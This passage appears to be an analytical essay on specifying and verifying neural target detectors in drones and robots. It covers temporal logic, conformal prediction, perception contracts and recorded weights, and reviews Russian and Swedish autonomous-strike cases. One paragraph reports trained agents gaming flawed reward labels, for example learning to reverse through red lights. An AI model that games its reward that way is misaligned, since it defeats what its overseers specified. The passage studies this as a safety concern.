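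*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. A robot moves on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine, and its sensor is right 99% of the time on either kind of square. When the sensor reports a coffee machine, there is only a 65% chance that one is there. If the robot stays put and the sensor repeats the report twice, software that treats each report as new evidence raises its estimate to 96%, although the repeated reports add no information. A drone running such software would also become more confident without justification as it circled a suspicious container.

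### Calculating the risk for a whole mission

Some researchers replace the yes-or-no proof with a calculation of the probability that the formula holds. Badithela and colleagues start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each true class. At each step their model draws a label at random, using the table's frequencies, and the car acts on it. In one matrix the classifier recognises a pedestrian two times in three. A car that starts at top speed, ten cells per step, satisfies the formula only if it avoids reading the pavement as empty for nine steps and recognises the pedestrian at the tenth. The probability of this is (12/15)^9 × 10/15, or about 9% (the paper misprints 0.0895 as 0.895).

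The model draws each label independently, which may overstate the risk that the car fails to stop. If the classifier instead gave the same pedestrian the same label at every step, the car would stop whenever that label was right, which is 67% of the time. Assuming independence overstates the risk when success needs a long run of correct labels, and understates it when safety depends on wrong labels not lasting.

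In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) study errors that share a cause. Their example is a network that guides aircraft along taxiways. It estimates heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. An average over both would overstate the network's accuracy for a plane that taxis entirely in the dark, so they give each lighting condition its own confusion matrix. They can then bound the chance that the plane strays too far from the centreline, even if the order of light and dark conditions isn't known in advance. Within one condition, though, their probabilistic model draws a new estimate at each step, so it can't represent a patch of tarmac that the network always misreads.

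The detection rate can also vary within a single entry of such a table. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study automatic braking in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a standard object detector. A model that gives each band of distances a single detection rate may overstate safety, because the rate at the far edge of a band can be lower than the band's average. Cleaveland and colleagues instead give each band a range of probabilities, wide enough to allow for this variation and for the limited test data. They prove that the resulting safety estimate is, with high probability, no higher than the true figure. Their experiments agreed with this result, while simpler models failed the same check. The detector in their model has no memory either, so the calculation does not account for an obstacle that the detector misses every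 time.

### What systems learn from noisy labels

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards. Much of the research on temporal-logic tasks for such software assumes that it observes the propositions either perfectly or with some noise, according to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025). The task is often written as a reward machine, an automaton much like the drone's that also gives out rewards as it changes state.

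Parac and colleagues had agents learn both the reward machine and the behaviour, with sensor reports that were 100%, 90% or 80% reliable. The tasks were errands on the office grid and touching coloured balls in order. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first event in a task were noisy. A method that treated every label as correct did well on the office errands without noise and much worse with it. On the hardest errand, visiting four places in order, it failed to learn at either noise level. Their own method, which keeps a probability for each state of the machine, solved nearly all the tasks but had some trouble with the four-place errand at 80%. When they varied the number of places at 80% reliability, the agents did well with up to three, did less well with four and mostly failed with five, because a sequence without errors becomes less likely with every added step.

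Two of Parac and colleagues' side experiments are closer to the drone's situation. In one, a threshold turned probabilities into true or false. With 80% reliable sensors, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every report and the agent learned nothing. In the other, all the sensors for a simple errand were noisy, and at every step the machine had a small chance of jumping to its final state by mistake. These chances added up over an episode and could end the task early, as they do over the drone's 6,000 frames. Parac and colleagues assume that each proposition depends only on its own sensor's report, and their updates treat repeated reports as independent. They say this did little harm in their tests. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024).

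*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows the harm of treating repeated events as independent when they aren't. It compares three ways of tracking the task, with eight training runs for each. In one example, a robot has to mine gold and estimates a 30% chance that a square contains it. Software that treats every dig as independent puts the chance of having found gold after k digs there at 1 − 0.7^k, which is 97% after ten. The true chance stays at 30%, because the square either has gold or doesn't. The trained robot dug repeatedly in the same places before it went to deliver its gold. In another task, a cleaning robot built on the same assumption wandered outside the kitchen until its software gave a probability close to 1 that the chores were done.

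Treating labels as certain caused a different failure. A simulated car could not see the traffic light when it reversed through a junction. Because the light was red less than half the time, the software always assumed that the car had broken no rule, and the car learned to reverse through red lights. A drone controller rewarded for reaching "done" could similarly learn to prefer angles from which containers look like trucks. Training can also help, as in a task with coloured pillars where the robots learned to move close enough to a pillar to remove any doubt about whether they had reached it.

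The approach that did well in every task predicts the automaton's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated looks at one object are not separate evidence. To train it, Li and colleagues needed recorded runs that included the true state of the task at every step, and they warn that it could do badly where some events are too rare to learn from. For the drone, that would mean recording many flights and establishing what every reported object really was, including the rare ambulance.

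## Can a specification be made to bind its detector?

In the formulas so far, a single word has stood for the whole detector. Engineers can add to the specification by requiring a minimum level of certainty before the word counts as true, setting rules for how the detector's output may change over time, working with sets of possible classes, limiting the errors the detector may make, or recording exactly which detector goes with the formula. None of these methods fully determines which objects belong to the target class, but some quantify how often the detector may be wrong.

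### Certainty as part of the proposition

With an ordinary detector, the confidence threshold sits in a settings file. *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* moves it into the formula. Its robots keep a map of landmarks, and for each landmark the map has a bell-shaped probability distribution for the position and a list of probabilities for the class. A proposition about class c is true when

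max over landmarks i of [P(‖p − xᵢ‖ ≤ r) · dᵢ(c)] ≥ 1 − δ

Here p is the robot's position, xᵢ is the uncertain position of landmark i, r is a distance, dᵢ(c) is the probability that landmark i belongs to class c, and δ is a tolerance that the user chooses. At least one landmark must be close enough and of the right class, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In an invented example, δ is 0.2 and the drone estimates a 95% probability that an object is within range and an 88% probability that it is a vehicle. The product is 0.836, so "vehicle" is true. If the vehicle probability drops to 80%, the product is 0.76 and "vehicle" is false. A separate proposition about position alone is true when the spread of the position estimate is below a set bound.

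The planner can predict how much a closer look will shrink the position error, so it can send a robot past a landmark just to locate it better. On one vague map, it found a valid path in about five seconds, while an earlier planner without this ability found none. But the planner can't predict what the recogniser will report. It plans with the current class probabilities, and the robot updates them as it moves and plans again if necessary.

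In one experiment, a simulated drone had to bring supplies to a person in a city without hitting a pole, with r at 0.2 metres and δ at 0.2. Its starting map wrongly gave "person" as the most likely class for the pole. The drone set off towards the pole, corrected its estimate as it got closer, and reached the real person after replanning five times. The recogniser was only a table of error rates (right for 80% of people, 75% of cars and 90% of poles), so the experiment tested the planner, not a neural network. There is no guarantee that a valid path will still exist when the robot has to replan.

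The formula worked well here partly because the drone had to come within 20 centimetres of the person, and by then it had made a second observation. A drone that attacks from a kilometre away makes no second observation unless somebody writes one into the mission.

Engineers also need to choose the tolerance carefully when NOT comes before the proposition. With δ at 0.2, "NOT ambulance" is true whenever the product is below 0.8, so the guard would permit an attack on a nearby object with a 75% chance of being an ambulance. The logic of Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues avoids this because it also requires a high probability for the negated statement. Because each map-based proposition has its own δ, an engineer can get similar protection by setting the δ for "ambulance" to 0.95, so that a 5% chance is enough to block the attack.

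Putting δ in the formula fixes one part of the decision rule, because nobody can lower the threshold without changing the text of the specification. But the specification doesn't fix the weights that produce the probabilities dᵢ(c), and the method is only as good as those probabilities. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes such planners for assuming known sensor models and Gaussian noise, and for treating the maps' probabilities as true probabilities. If the network is overconfident, a formula that requires 80% certainty may be satisfied when the true probability is only 50%. Yiannis Kantaros and George Pappas worked on both papers, so the criticism comes partly from the method's own designers. The 2025 paper proposes using conformal prediction to calibrate the map against labelled examples.

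### Rules for the detector's output over time

An engineer can also write a specification about the detector itself. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), from 2018, adds variables for the objects in each video frame, together with their classes and confidence scores. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends TQTL to boxes and regions in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. The paper cites the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, as a reason for such rules. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software kept changing the pedestrian's class and so could not predict their path.

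One of their requirements is that a new object gets a class within a second and then keeps it until it disappears. In the notation used here, the part about keeping the class is:

ALWAYS, for every object a: ALWAYS, for every later object b: (id(b) = id(a)) IMPLIES (class(b) = class(a))

The value id is the number a tracker gives each object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried the rule on six frames of street video, about a fifth of a second. The detector labelled one object "cyclist" in the first two frames and "pedestrian" in the third, which violates the rule. A cyclist cannot dismount in a twenty-fifth of a second, so at least one label was wrong, and the software could establish this without being given the correct label. If the rule is too strict for a real detector, the researchers suggest requiring the right class in four frames out of five.

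The drone's engineers could connect a check like this to the mission by defining a proposition "stable", true when an object has kept its class for the past two seconds, and requiring "ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES (vehicle AND stable))". *PerceMon* (2021) covers monitoring such rules while a system runs, and *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) shows how a TQTL rule can serve as one fault test among several. Another test in that paper checks that an obstacle does not vanish while it is still in the sensor's field of view.

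These rules are useful because they keep an object's label from flickering, so the set of objects that count as vehicles changes less during a flight. But they don't determine which objects are in the set, and an error that persists from frame to frame doesn't violate them.

The rules also depend on the tracker. Later in the same six frames, the tracker gives the cyclist's number to a nearby pedestrian, so the data wrongly show an object changing class.

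The logic can also use correct labels where people have supplied them, so an engineer can specify how far, how often and under what conditions the detector may depart from those labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ran their rules on the human labels in public driving datasets and found inconsistencies, so the method can check the labels as well as the detector. They cite a proposal to use TQTL to compare two pedestrian detectors in extreme weather. After an update, an armed force could similarly require that the new detector report as a vehicle only what the old one also reported as a vehicle. This rule would have caught the tractor whose score rose overnight, provided that the recorded images included a tractor. Such a test gives no assurance about objects that are not in the recordings.

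### Sets of classes instead of single labels

Conformal prediction uses the detector's probabilities without assuming they are accurate. It outputs a set of classes that contains the true class with a probability of at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

Take 999 labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and let α be 0.01. For each image, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true class. A high score means that the network did badly. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

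⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

The 990th smallest score is the cut-off, ŝ. For a new image, the software outputs every class whose probability is at least 1 − ŝ. If ŝ is 0.93, it outputs every class with a probability of at least 0.07. All the numbers in the table are invented, and no class outside the table reaches 0.07.

| Object | "truck" | "tractor" | "ambulance" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
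| Army truck in the open | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | {truck} |
| Army truck under trees | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | {truck, tractor} |
| Ambulance seen from above | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.15 | {truck, ambulance} |

An ordinary detector would report all three objects as trucks. If the detector instead reports a set of classes for each object, the specification can forbid an attack unless every class in the set is a permitted target. If only trucks are permitted, the drone may attack the truck in the open but neither of the other objects, even though the one under the trees is also a truck.

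The guarantee comes from ranking the new image's score together with the 999 others. If the new image is no different in kind from the rest, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, and whenever it is, the true class is in the set. This argument holds however good or bad the network is, but a poor network produces large sets.

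Exchangeability is the condition that the new image is no different in kind from the others. Formally, the joint probability of the images does not depend on their order. Roughly, if you shuffled all 1,000 images, nobody could pick out the new one more reliably than by chance. Drawing every image at random from the same pool satisfies exchangeability.

Exchangeability fails in a new theatre of war. If the calibration images show green farmland and the new one shows a desert, anyone could pick out the new one. Its score may well tend to be higher than the others, and the figure of 990 in 1,000 no longer applies. An adversary may also break exchangeability on purpose, by trying twenty paint schemes on a truck and keeping the one that detectors handle worst. The image is then no longer a random draw. Even a normal flight causes difficulty, because fifty frames of one ambulance are not independent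 draws.

Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated frames by treating a whole environment as one draw. They built simulated outdoor scenes with a car, a truck, a person and nine trees, where a wheeled robot had to reach a goal while staying at least 4 metres from people, 2 metres from trucks and smaller distances from cars and trees. The score for each scene is the robot's worst labelling error anywhere on its map, at any time, along any path. In practice they used ten paths per scene, because checking every path is impossible. They calibrated on 50 scenes and tested on 61, with α at 0.1.

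| Planner | Scenes in which the true label was never missing | Missions completed | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Sets built from the map's own probabilities | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

Most of the other planners' failures involved partly hidden objects. In one scene, the most likely label for a person behind trees was "tree", which would have let the robot come much too close. The conformal set contained "tree", "person" and free space, so the robot kept the distance required for a person.

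The first column is a slightly unfair measure of the middle planner. The planner's 90% target applied to each map cell separately, but the test required every cell to be right at all times, so the planner might have failed even with perfect probabilities. The difference in completed missions is better evidence that the calibration helped.

Sundarsingh and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability by placing one to ten trees at random and changing the light to dawn or dusk. The share of scenes in which the true label was never missing fell to 80.3%, below the promised 90%. The robot still completed 93.4% of its missions, because a missing label does not always lead to a collision or a near miss. These changes were mild compared with moving to a new continent or facing an enemy that uses paint to fool the detector.

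The guarantee also covers 99% of all images, whereas a commander would want a guarantee about attacks. Suppose the sets omit the true class in 100 of 10,000 images, as α allows, and only 200 of the 10,000 produce a set that permits an attack. Up to half of those 200 permissions could then be wrong.

A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for a rare class. If one image in 200 shows an ambulance, the sets could omit "ambulance" every time and still contain the true class for 99% of images. Engineers can calibrate separately on ambulances, but with α at 0.01 they need at least 99 labelled images of them. The list of classes also needs an entry such as "none of these", or the set could never contain the true class of a market stall.

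Within these limits, conformal prediction comes closer than the other methods to fixing which objects belong to the class, because it bounds how often the prediction set omits the true class, meaning the label the annotators gave. If their guide counted tractors as trucks, the sets would be calibrated to that definition, even if the commander's was different.

The standard criticism is that war makes exchangeability unrealistic. Some researchers reply that robust versions of the method can tolerate a stated amount of change, and Sundarsingh and colleagues plan to try these. They help more with weather than with an enemy, who can cause more change than the stated amount. Another reply is that calibration takes little effort compared with retraining, so a force could repeat it in each new region. The force would still need several hundred labelled images from that region, preferably before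 the first attack there.

Speed is less of an obstacle. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) adds a conformal method to a small YOLO detector, which still processes 39 frames a second on a compact computer. At the same 90% coverage, the method's margin of error is 51 pixels, compared with 102 for the standard method. However, this margin applies only to an object's location, not its identity.

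### Contracts for the detector

A proof about the mission can assume that the detector is right, but then it guarantees little when the detector is wrong. A perception contract replaces this assumption with a weaker one that engineers can test. It states how wrong the detector can be before the controller fails.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a rule M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of acceptable detector outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

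- Conformance: for every safe state x and every environment e under consideration, the detector's output h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every safe state x and every output in M(x), the controller's response keeps the system in a safe state.

In their example, one car follows another. Suppose the true gap is 20 metres and the contract accepts any estimate from 17 to 22 metres (invented numbers). Correctness means the controller brakes early enough for every estimate in that range. Engineers can prove this mathematically because it involves only the controller and the physics of the car. Conformance means the network's estimates stay within the range in rain, fog and sunshine. Nobody can prove that for a large network, so engineers check it on data.

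On the road, the true gap is unknown, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. They work out every gap that could have produced the detector's estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. They learned this reverse contract from data with a second neural network. They tested the correction in 45 simulated scenarios where vision errors had led to safety violations. It kept the car safe in 33 and made those trips only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the learned contract, which was based on data rather than proof and did not fully conform to the detector.

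According to *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), researchers have also used contracts for lane following, drone landing and formation flight. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) accepts contracts that are only approximately correct and measures how often they fail.

Most of these contracts limit errors in distance or position. Classes have no such scale, so contracts about them have to use error rates. *Pacti* (2023), a tool for combining contracts, has an example with three classes: pedestrian, other object and empty. For each class, it finds a straight line that gives the lowest probability of satisfying the controller's formula at a given detection rate. If the line were 1.5 × rate − 0.5 and the system had to succeed 97% of the time, the detector would need to recognise at least 98% of pedestrians (these numbers are also invented). The tool derives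 the detector's requirement from the requirement for the whole system and what the controller can deliver.

The same reasoning gives a contract for the drone. Suppose a flight passes thirty objects that look like vehicles, and the commander accepts a 1% chance of a false attack per flight. If the detector's errors are independent, it may misread no more than about one object in 3,000. To support that claim with 95% confidence, testers would need to show it about 9,000 different look-alikes without an error. This is a lot of testing, but it turns the commander's tolerance into a test that a supplier can pass or fail. Hekmatnejad and colleagues make a similar point about carmakers and their suppliers. Any behaviour is acceptable unless somebody states, for example, the minimum width in pixels at which the classifier must identify an object correctly.

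A contract limits how often the detector may disagree with human labels, whichever network is installed. It does not fix the decision rule, so the supplier can change the weights every week as long as each new network passes testing. For a commander, this limit is arguably worth more than an unchanged file of weights.

The main objection is that a test covers only the conditions tested. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) acknowledges that its own error bound is useful only while the system stays close to states it visited in training, and it designs the controller to keep the system close to them. A drone's engineers could do something similar for some conditions by adding "ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES tested_altitude)" to the specification, along with similar limits for camera angle and time of day. These limits would be good additions to almost any mission, since they depend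 on instruments and not on the detector. But the drone cannot control what the enemy paints, builds or parks beneath it, and those conditions probably matter most.

### Recording the detector with the formula

The simplest approach, which requires no new mathematics, is to freeze the detector and record it together with the formula. The specification is then the pair (formula, record), so changing either one produces a new specification.

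The record can use cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing even one digit of the file almost certainly changes the code.

| Item in the record | A change that it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Weights, in the compressed form that flies | Retraining, or a different compression |
| Word list or prompt, and the table that merges classes | "Military vehicle" becomes "vehicle" |
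| Threshold, overlap setting and tracker rule | 0.60 becomes 0.50 |
| Software that resizes the camera image | A new camera driver |
| Test images, their labels and the results | A test on easier images |

At start-up, the drone's software would recompute the codes and compare them with the record. The formula can include the result, as in "ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES record_matches)". Like a geofence, this limit holds however bad the detector is, as long as nobody has tampered with the comparison software.

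When a code identifying the detector's weights is on record, new weights loaded overnight will be noticed because their code won't match. The officer approved the specification with the old weights, and that approval does not extend to the new ones. The target class is then fixed by rule, and any departure from the rule is visible.

Research on temporal-logic missions seems to have paid little attention to this kind of record-keeping. The nearest idea in the work discussed here comes from Bensalem and colleagues, who cite the slogan "data is the new specification" and call for a systematic way to collect, clean, label and manage data. The slogan suggests a good reason to include the test images. Nobody can define "vehicle" in a formula, but a few thousand pictures labeled "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" show fairly closely what the commander meant. An officer can look through them, notice that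 all the tractors are labeled "vehicle", and object.

A record shows that the detector is the same, but not that it performs well. It can also do harm if it discourages people from fixing errors. Bensalem and colleagues describe the engineering of learned components as iterative, with continuous improvement as the goal, and slow approval for every change hinders that improvement.

A record of the detector doesn't prevent changes to it. If the test images and a contract are part of the specification, software can check a new detector against both and list every test object whose truth value has changed. An officer could then approve a change such as "no longer reports these 14 stalls, now reports these 2 tractors" in an afternoon. Whether the change also requires a new legal review of the weapon is a separate question. Engineers would have to add fresh test images from time to time, because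 a detector tuned repeatedly against the same images will pass without being any better in the field.

Identical weights can produce slightly different scores on different chips. A safer specification therefore also records the detector's scores on a few hundred images and requires the drone to reproduce them on its own computer before each flight.

### New words at run time

Almost all of this work used detectors with a fixed list of classes. The simulated delivery drone could recognise people, cars and poles. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' detector had three classes, and Sundarsingh and colleagues used a network trained to recognise a standard list of everyday objects.

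The closest attempt with an open vocabulary is a still untested design by Sakano and colleagues. Its label scores for each pixel resemble the class probabilities in the uncertain maps. The design also monitors rules with time limits during the flight, such as leaving an area of grass within five seconds of entering it. The monitor checks the robot's behaviour against the model's labels, so "grass" means whatever the model marks as grass. The design relies on people to translate the rules into logic correctly by hand. Sundarsingh and colleagues also cite a 2025 mapping method that accepts words from an open dictionary and estimates its own uncertainty, but they warn that methods of this general kind often rely on confidence scores that are not true probabilities.

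The other approaches could work with open-vocabulary detectors too, but each requires some preparation before an operator can use a new word.

| Approach | What a new word requires |
|---|---|
| Certainty in the proposition | A list of rival words, since the class probabilities must add up to 1 |
| Rules for output over time | A list of synonyms, or a switch from "truck" to "lorry" counts as a change of class |
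| Conformal prediction | Labelled calibration images for that word |
| Contracts | A test of the error rate for that word |
| Recording | A new entry in the record, and so a new specification |

Conformal prediction might be able to cover a new phrase without labelled images for that phrase. Engineers could collect the phrases that operators actually type, pair each with labelled images, and calibrate on the pairs. The guarantee would then cover a new phrase as long as it was typical of what operators type. But it would hold only on average over phrases, so the error rate for any particular phrase could be much higher than the guaranteed rate. The guarantee would be least reliable for an unusual phrase, such as the description of a target that nobody had foreseen.

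## What have weapons with learned target recognition done so far?

No public source describes a weapon that uses any of these methods or has a temporal-logic layer in its software. But in a few recent drones, as in the running formula, people reportedly fix an instruction before launch, and an onboard neural network then determines which objects belong to a category named in the instruction. The public evidence comes mainly from two Russian drones and a demonstration in Sweden.

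### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that an AI system had guided the drone that killed them. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft. The newspaper's evidence, set out in Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), came from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas.

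Part of the evidence is that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Reporters photographed the modules in two wrecked drones, though not in the fatal one, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

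These facts make it unlikely that anyone was steering the drones when they arrived. They don't show that the drones recognised objects by category, because the same camera and computer could compare the ground with stored pictures and follow a preset course, and investigators did find terrain images on the module. The evidence that they did recognise categories comes from the module's software. The module was unencrypted, and the Ukrainian experts say its code showed which categories of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack.

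From all this the experts infer that an operator sets a course to a particular site, such as a petrol station, and that the drone selects its final target there by itself. In this case the target was reportedly a propane tank. As a formula, the instruction would be:

(NOT engage) UNTIL (at_station AND propane_tank AND engage)

Nobody has reported finding such a formula on the drone. The formula only restates the instruction that the investigators describe, in which people choose the site and a network determines whether "propane_tank" is true.

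The drone never reached a propane tank. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station, and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded, scattering shrapnel. The three deaths are therefore not evidence of a misclassification. A perfect detector would not have prevented them either, since on this account people had sent an armed drone to a petrol station, and its target category was meant to include the propane tanks there. If the drone had hit a tank as intended, the explosion might well have been worse.

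Two articles published before the newspaper's report support parts of the story. On the day of the strike, KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* reported one dead and at least ten hurt, and said in its headline that Russia had "again" attacked a petrol station in the city. A repeat attack is weak evidence for the claim that people chose the site. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia*, had reported that Russia was deploying an autonomous Molniya in the region in large numbers. So Ukrainians did not invent the autonomous Molniya after the strike to explain the deaths.

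"AI-equipped Molniya" can also refer to a drone with much simpler software. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the ordinary Molniya has a homing system that takes over after an operator has locked onto a target. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background and does not classify it. An order carried out this way contains no learned category, because the operator has picked out one particular object. Meduza reports that until now armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for this last stage of an attack.

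### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that was first known to be used in combat in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate says the drone can use AI to search for and select targets, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 of them a day by mid-May.

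That month Beskrestnov reported an attack by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk. He said the drones detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, formed a circle, and then dived. If the targets were civilian and the drones selected them without help, Long War Journal suggests that either the AI could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its makers had deliberately included civilian vehicles as targets, which both armies often use.

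The two explanations call for different remedies. If the AI made a mistake, the network accepted objects that the commander did not mean, and better training might help. If the makers included civilian vehicles on purpose, the network worked as intended and the problem is the class they chose. Video of the attack would look the same in both cases. The drone's list of classes might show which explanation is right, but not if it contained only a merged class such as "vehicle".

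It is also possible that a person picked the targets. Long War Journal notes that an operator could fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network, and CSIS says that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, just after the attack, still contained modems. CSIS nevertheless treats what appears to be the same attack as showing that the drones selected targets on their own and made decisions as a group. That seems too confident, because it relies on one expert's account and the drones probably still had modems. CSIS is more careful elsewhere about inferring autonomy from a flight path. It asked Ukrainian specialists about footage of another Russian drone, the Lancet, hitting a fast boat, and they thought a human had probably steered the final approach.

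The evidence for autonomy is much stronger for later V2Us. Those recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication, and CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. It is less clear how the V2U classifies objects. CSIS says it reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 network, but also that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". YOLOv5 normally assigns objects to a fixed list of classes, so one of these descriptions may be imprecise.

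### The demonstration in Sweden

In January 2026, a drone attacked a vehicle on a snow-covered Swedish test range without a person selecting the target. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), which follows a TechRadar article, describes the flight. The drone, a BAE Systems model called ALMA, ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. The software detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits in advance, and someone pressed a button to start the run. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

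Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) is the best public description of the software. It covers a strike demonstration in Karlskoga, where BAE held its event. This may have been a different flight, because the article names another drone, the Airolit S1, and lists missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles as target types, but not an engineering vehicle. The detector is YOLOv8 Nano, a network small enough to run on the drone.

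When the detector finds several targets, the software ranks them by a weighted score whose criteria can change between missions. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the score is a target's value times the detector's confidence. A launcher with a value of 10 and a confidence of 0.50 scores 5.0, while a truck with a value of 4 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 3.8. The drone would choose the launcher, even though the detector is less confident about it. A commander might want that, but it makes an object more likely to be attacked if the detector misclassifies it as something valuable.

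The class name also affects where the software places an object. Scaleout estimates distance from a single camera, with the formula

distance = f × H / h

where H is the object's real size, h its size in the image in pixels, and f a constant of the camera. The software gets H from what it knows about the class. Suppose f is 1,000 and an object is 60 pixels long. If the detector calls it a launcher 12 metres long, the estimated distance is 200 metres. If it is really a car 4 metres long, the true distance is 67 metres. This weakens the limit "attack only inside the area", which is independent of the detector only when it concerns the drone's own position. If it concerns the target's position, and the software estimates that position from the class, a wrong name could move a car from outside the permitted area to inside it.

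Part of Scaleout's design resembles the automata derived from temporal logic. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last known position and keeps scanning. When the detector finds the target again with confidence above a threshold, the drone switches to steering towards it. An engineer could draw this as two states with a learned predicate that triggers the switch, though Scaleout does not mention temporal logic. If the software recognises the target only by its class, another vehicle of that class near the same spot would also trigger the switch.

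The demonstration shows that a small computer can carry out the whole sequence, from detection to attack, but it is poor evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. People had also arranged the range and knew what was on it. In Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026), the screen in Scaleout's demonstration shows the vehicle's designation with an identification probability of 89%, but such scores are often not true probabilities.

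Weapons that find their own targets are older than neural networks of this kind. InternetUA mentions the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which can attack radar transmitters whose location was unknown at launch. Its target category is a kind of radio signal, so engineers can define it in numbers, like the radar band discussed earlier.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine is testing AI systems that select targets independently in Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister cited by Meduza. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. This is weak evidence that the detectors work well, because Russia controls the territory and there is no published list of target categories, error rate or description of the detector.

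### Who chose the class, and who could check it?

| Case | Who chose the category | Where its boundary was stored | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia | Whoever trained the network; operators chose the site | Presumably in a network on the unencrypted module | Ukrainian investigators who hold the modules |
| V2U | Its makers, whom Long War Journal could not identify | Reportedly in a YOLOv5 network on board | Ukrainian analysts with recovered drones |
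| Sweden | Scaleout's engineers, and whoever set the mission's priorities | In the network, the threshold and the ranking formula | Scaleout and those it gives access to |
| Ukraine's tests | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In both Russian cases, the enemy is the outsider best placed to examine the target class. The readable code from Zaporizhzhia would give investigators the names of the categories. To learn where the boundaries lie, they would have to run the network on test pictures, for example of propane tanks, water tanks and grain silos, and see which ones it accepts. This would reveal far more than the names. An intact module would let them run such a test, and some of the drones did land without exploding, but none of the news accounts reports one. The test may soon become impossible, because Russian engineers now have a good reason to encrypt the module.

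A test of this kind would also go out of date once the model was retrained. Scaleout says its platform can automatically send updated models to single drones or whole swarms, and that units can improve a shared model with what they encounter in the field. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout and another company, AI Verse, plan to add computer-generated training data. Beskrestnov believed Russia was training the V2U's AI as it used the drones. CSIS describes a Russian system called Mushtra-E that retrains recognition networks near the front and loads them back onto drones, though CSIS does not connect the system to the V2U or the Molniya.

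The rule can also change during a flight. In an earlier trial, the United States, Britain and Australia updated the targeting algorithms of drones in flight, according to TWZ's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo*. After such an update, as after loading new weights overnight, the target class could differ from the one an officer approved before take-off.

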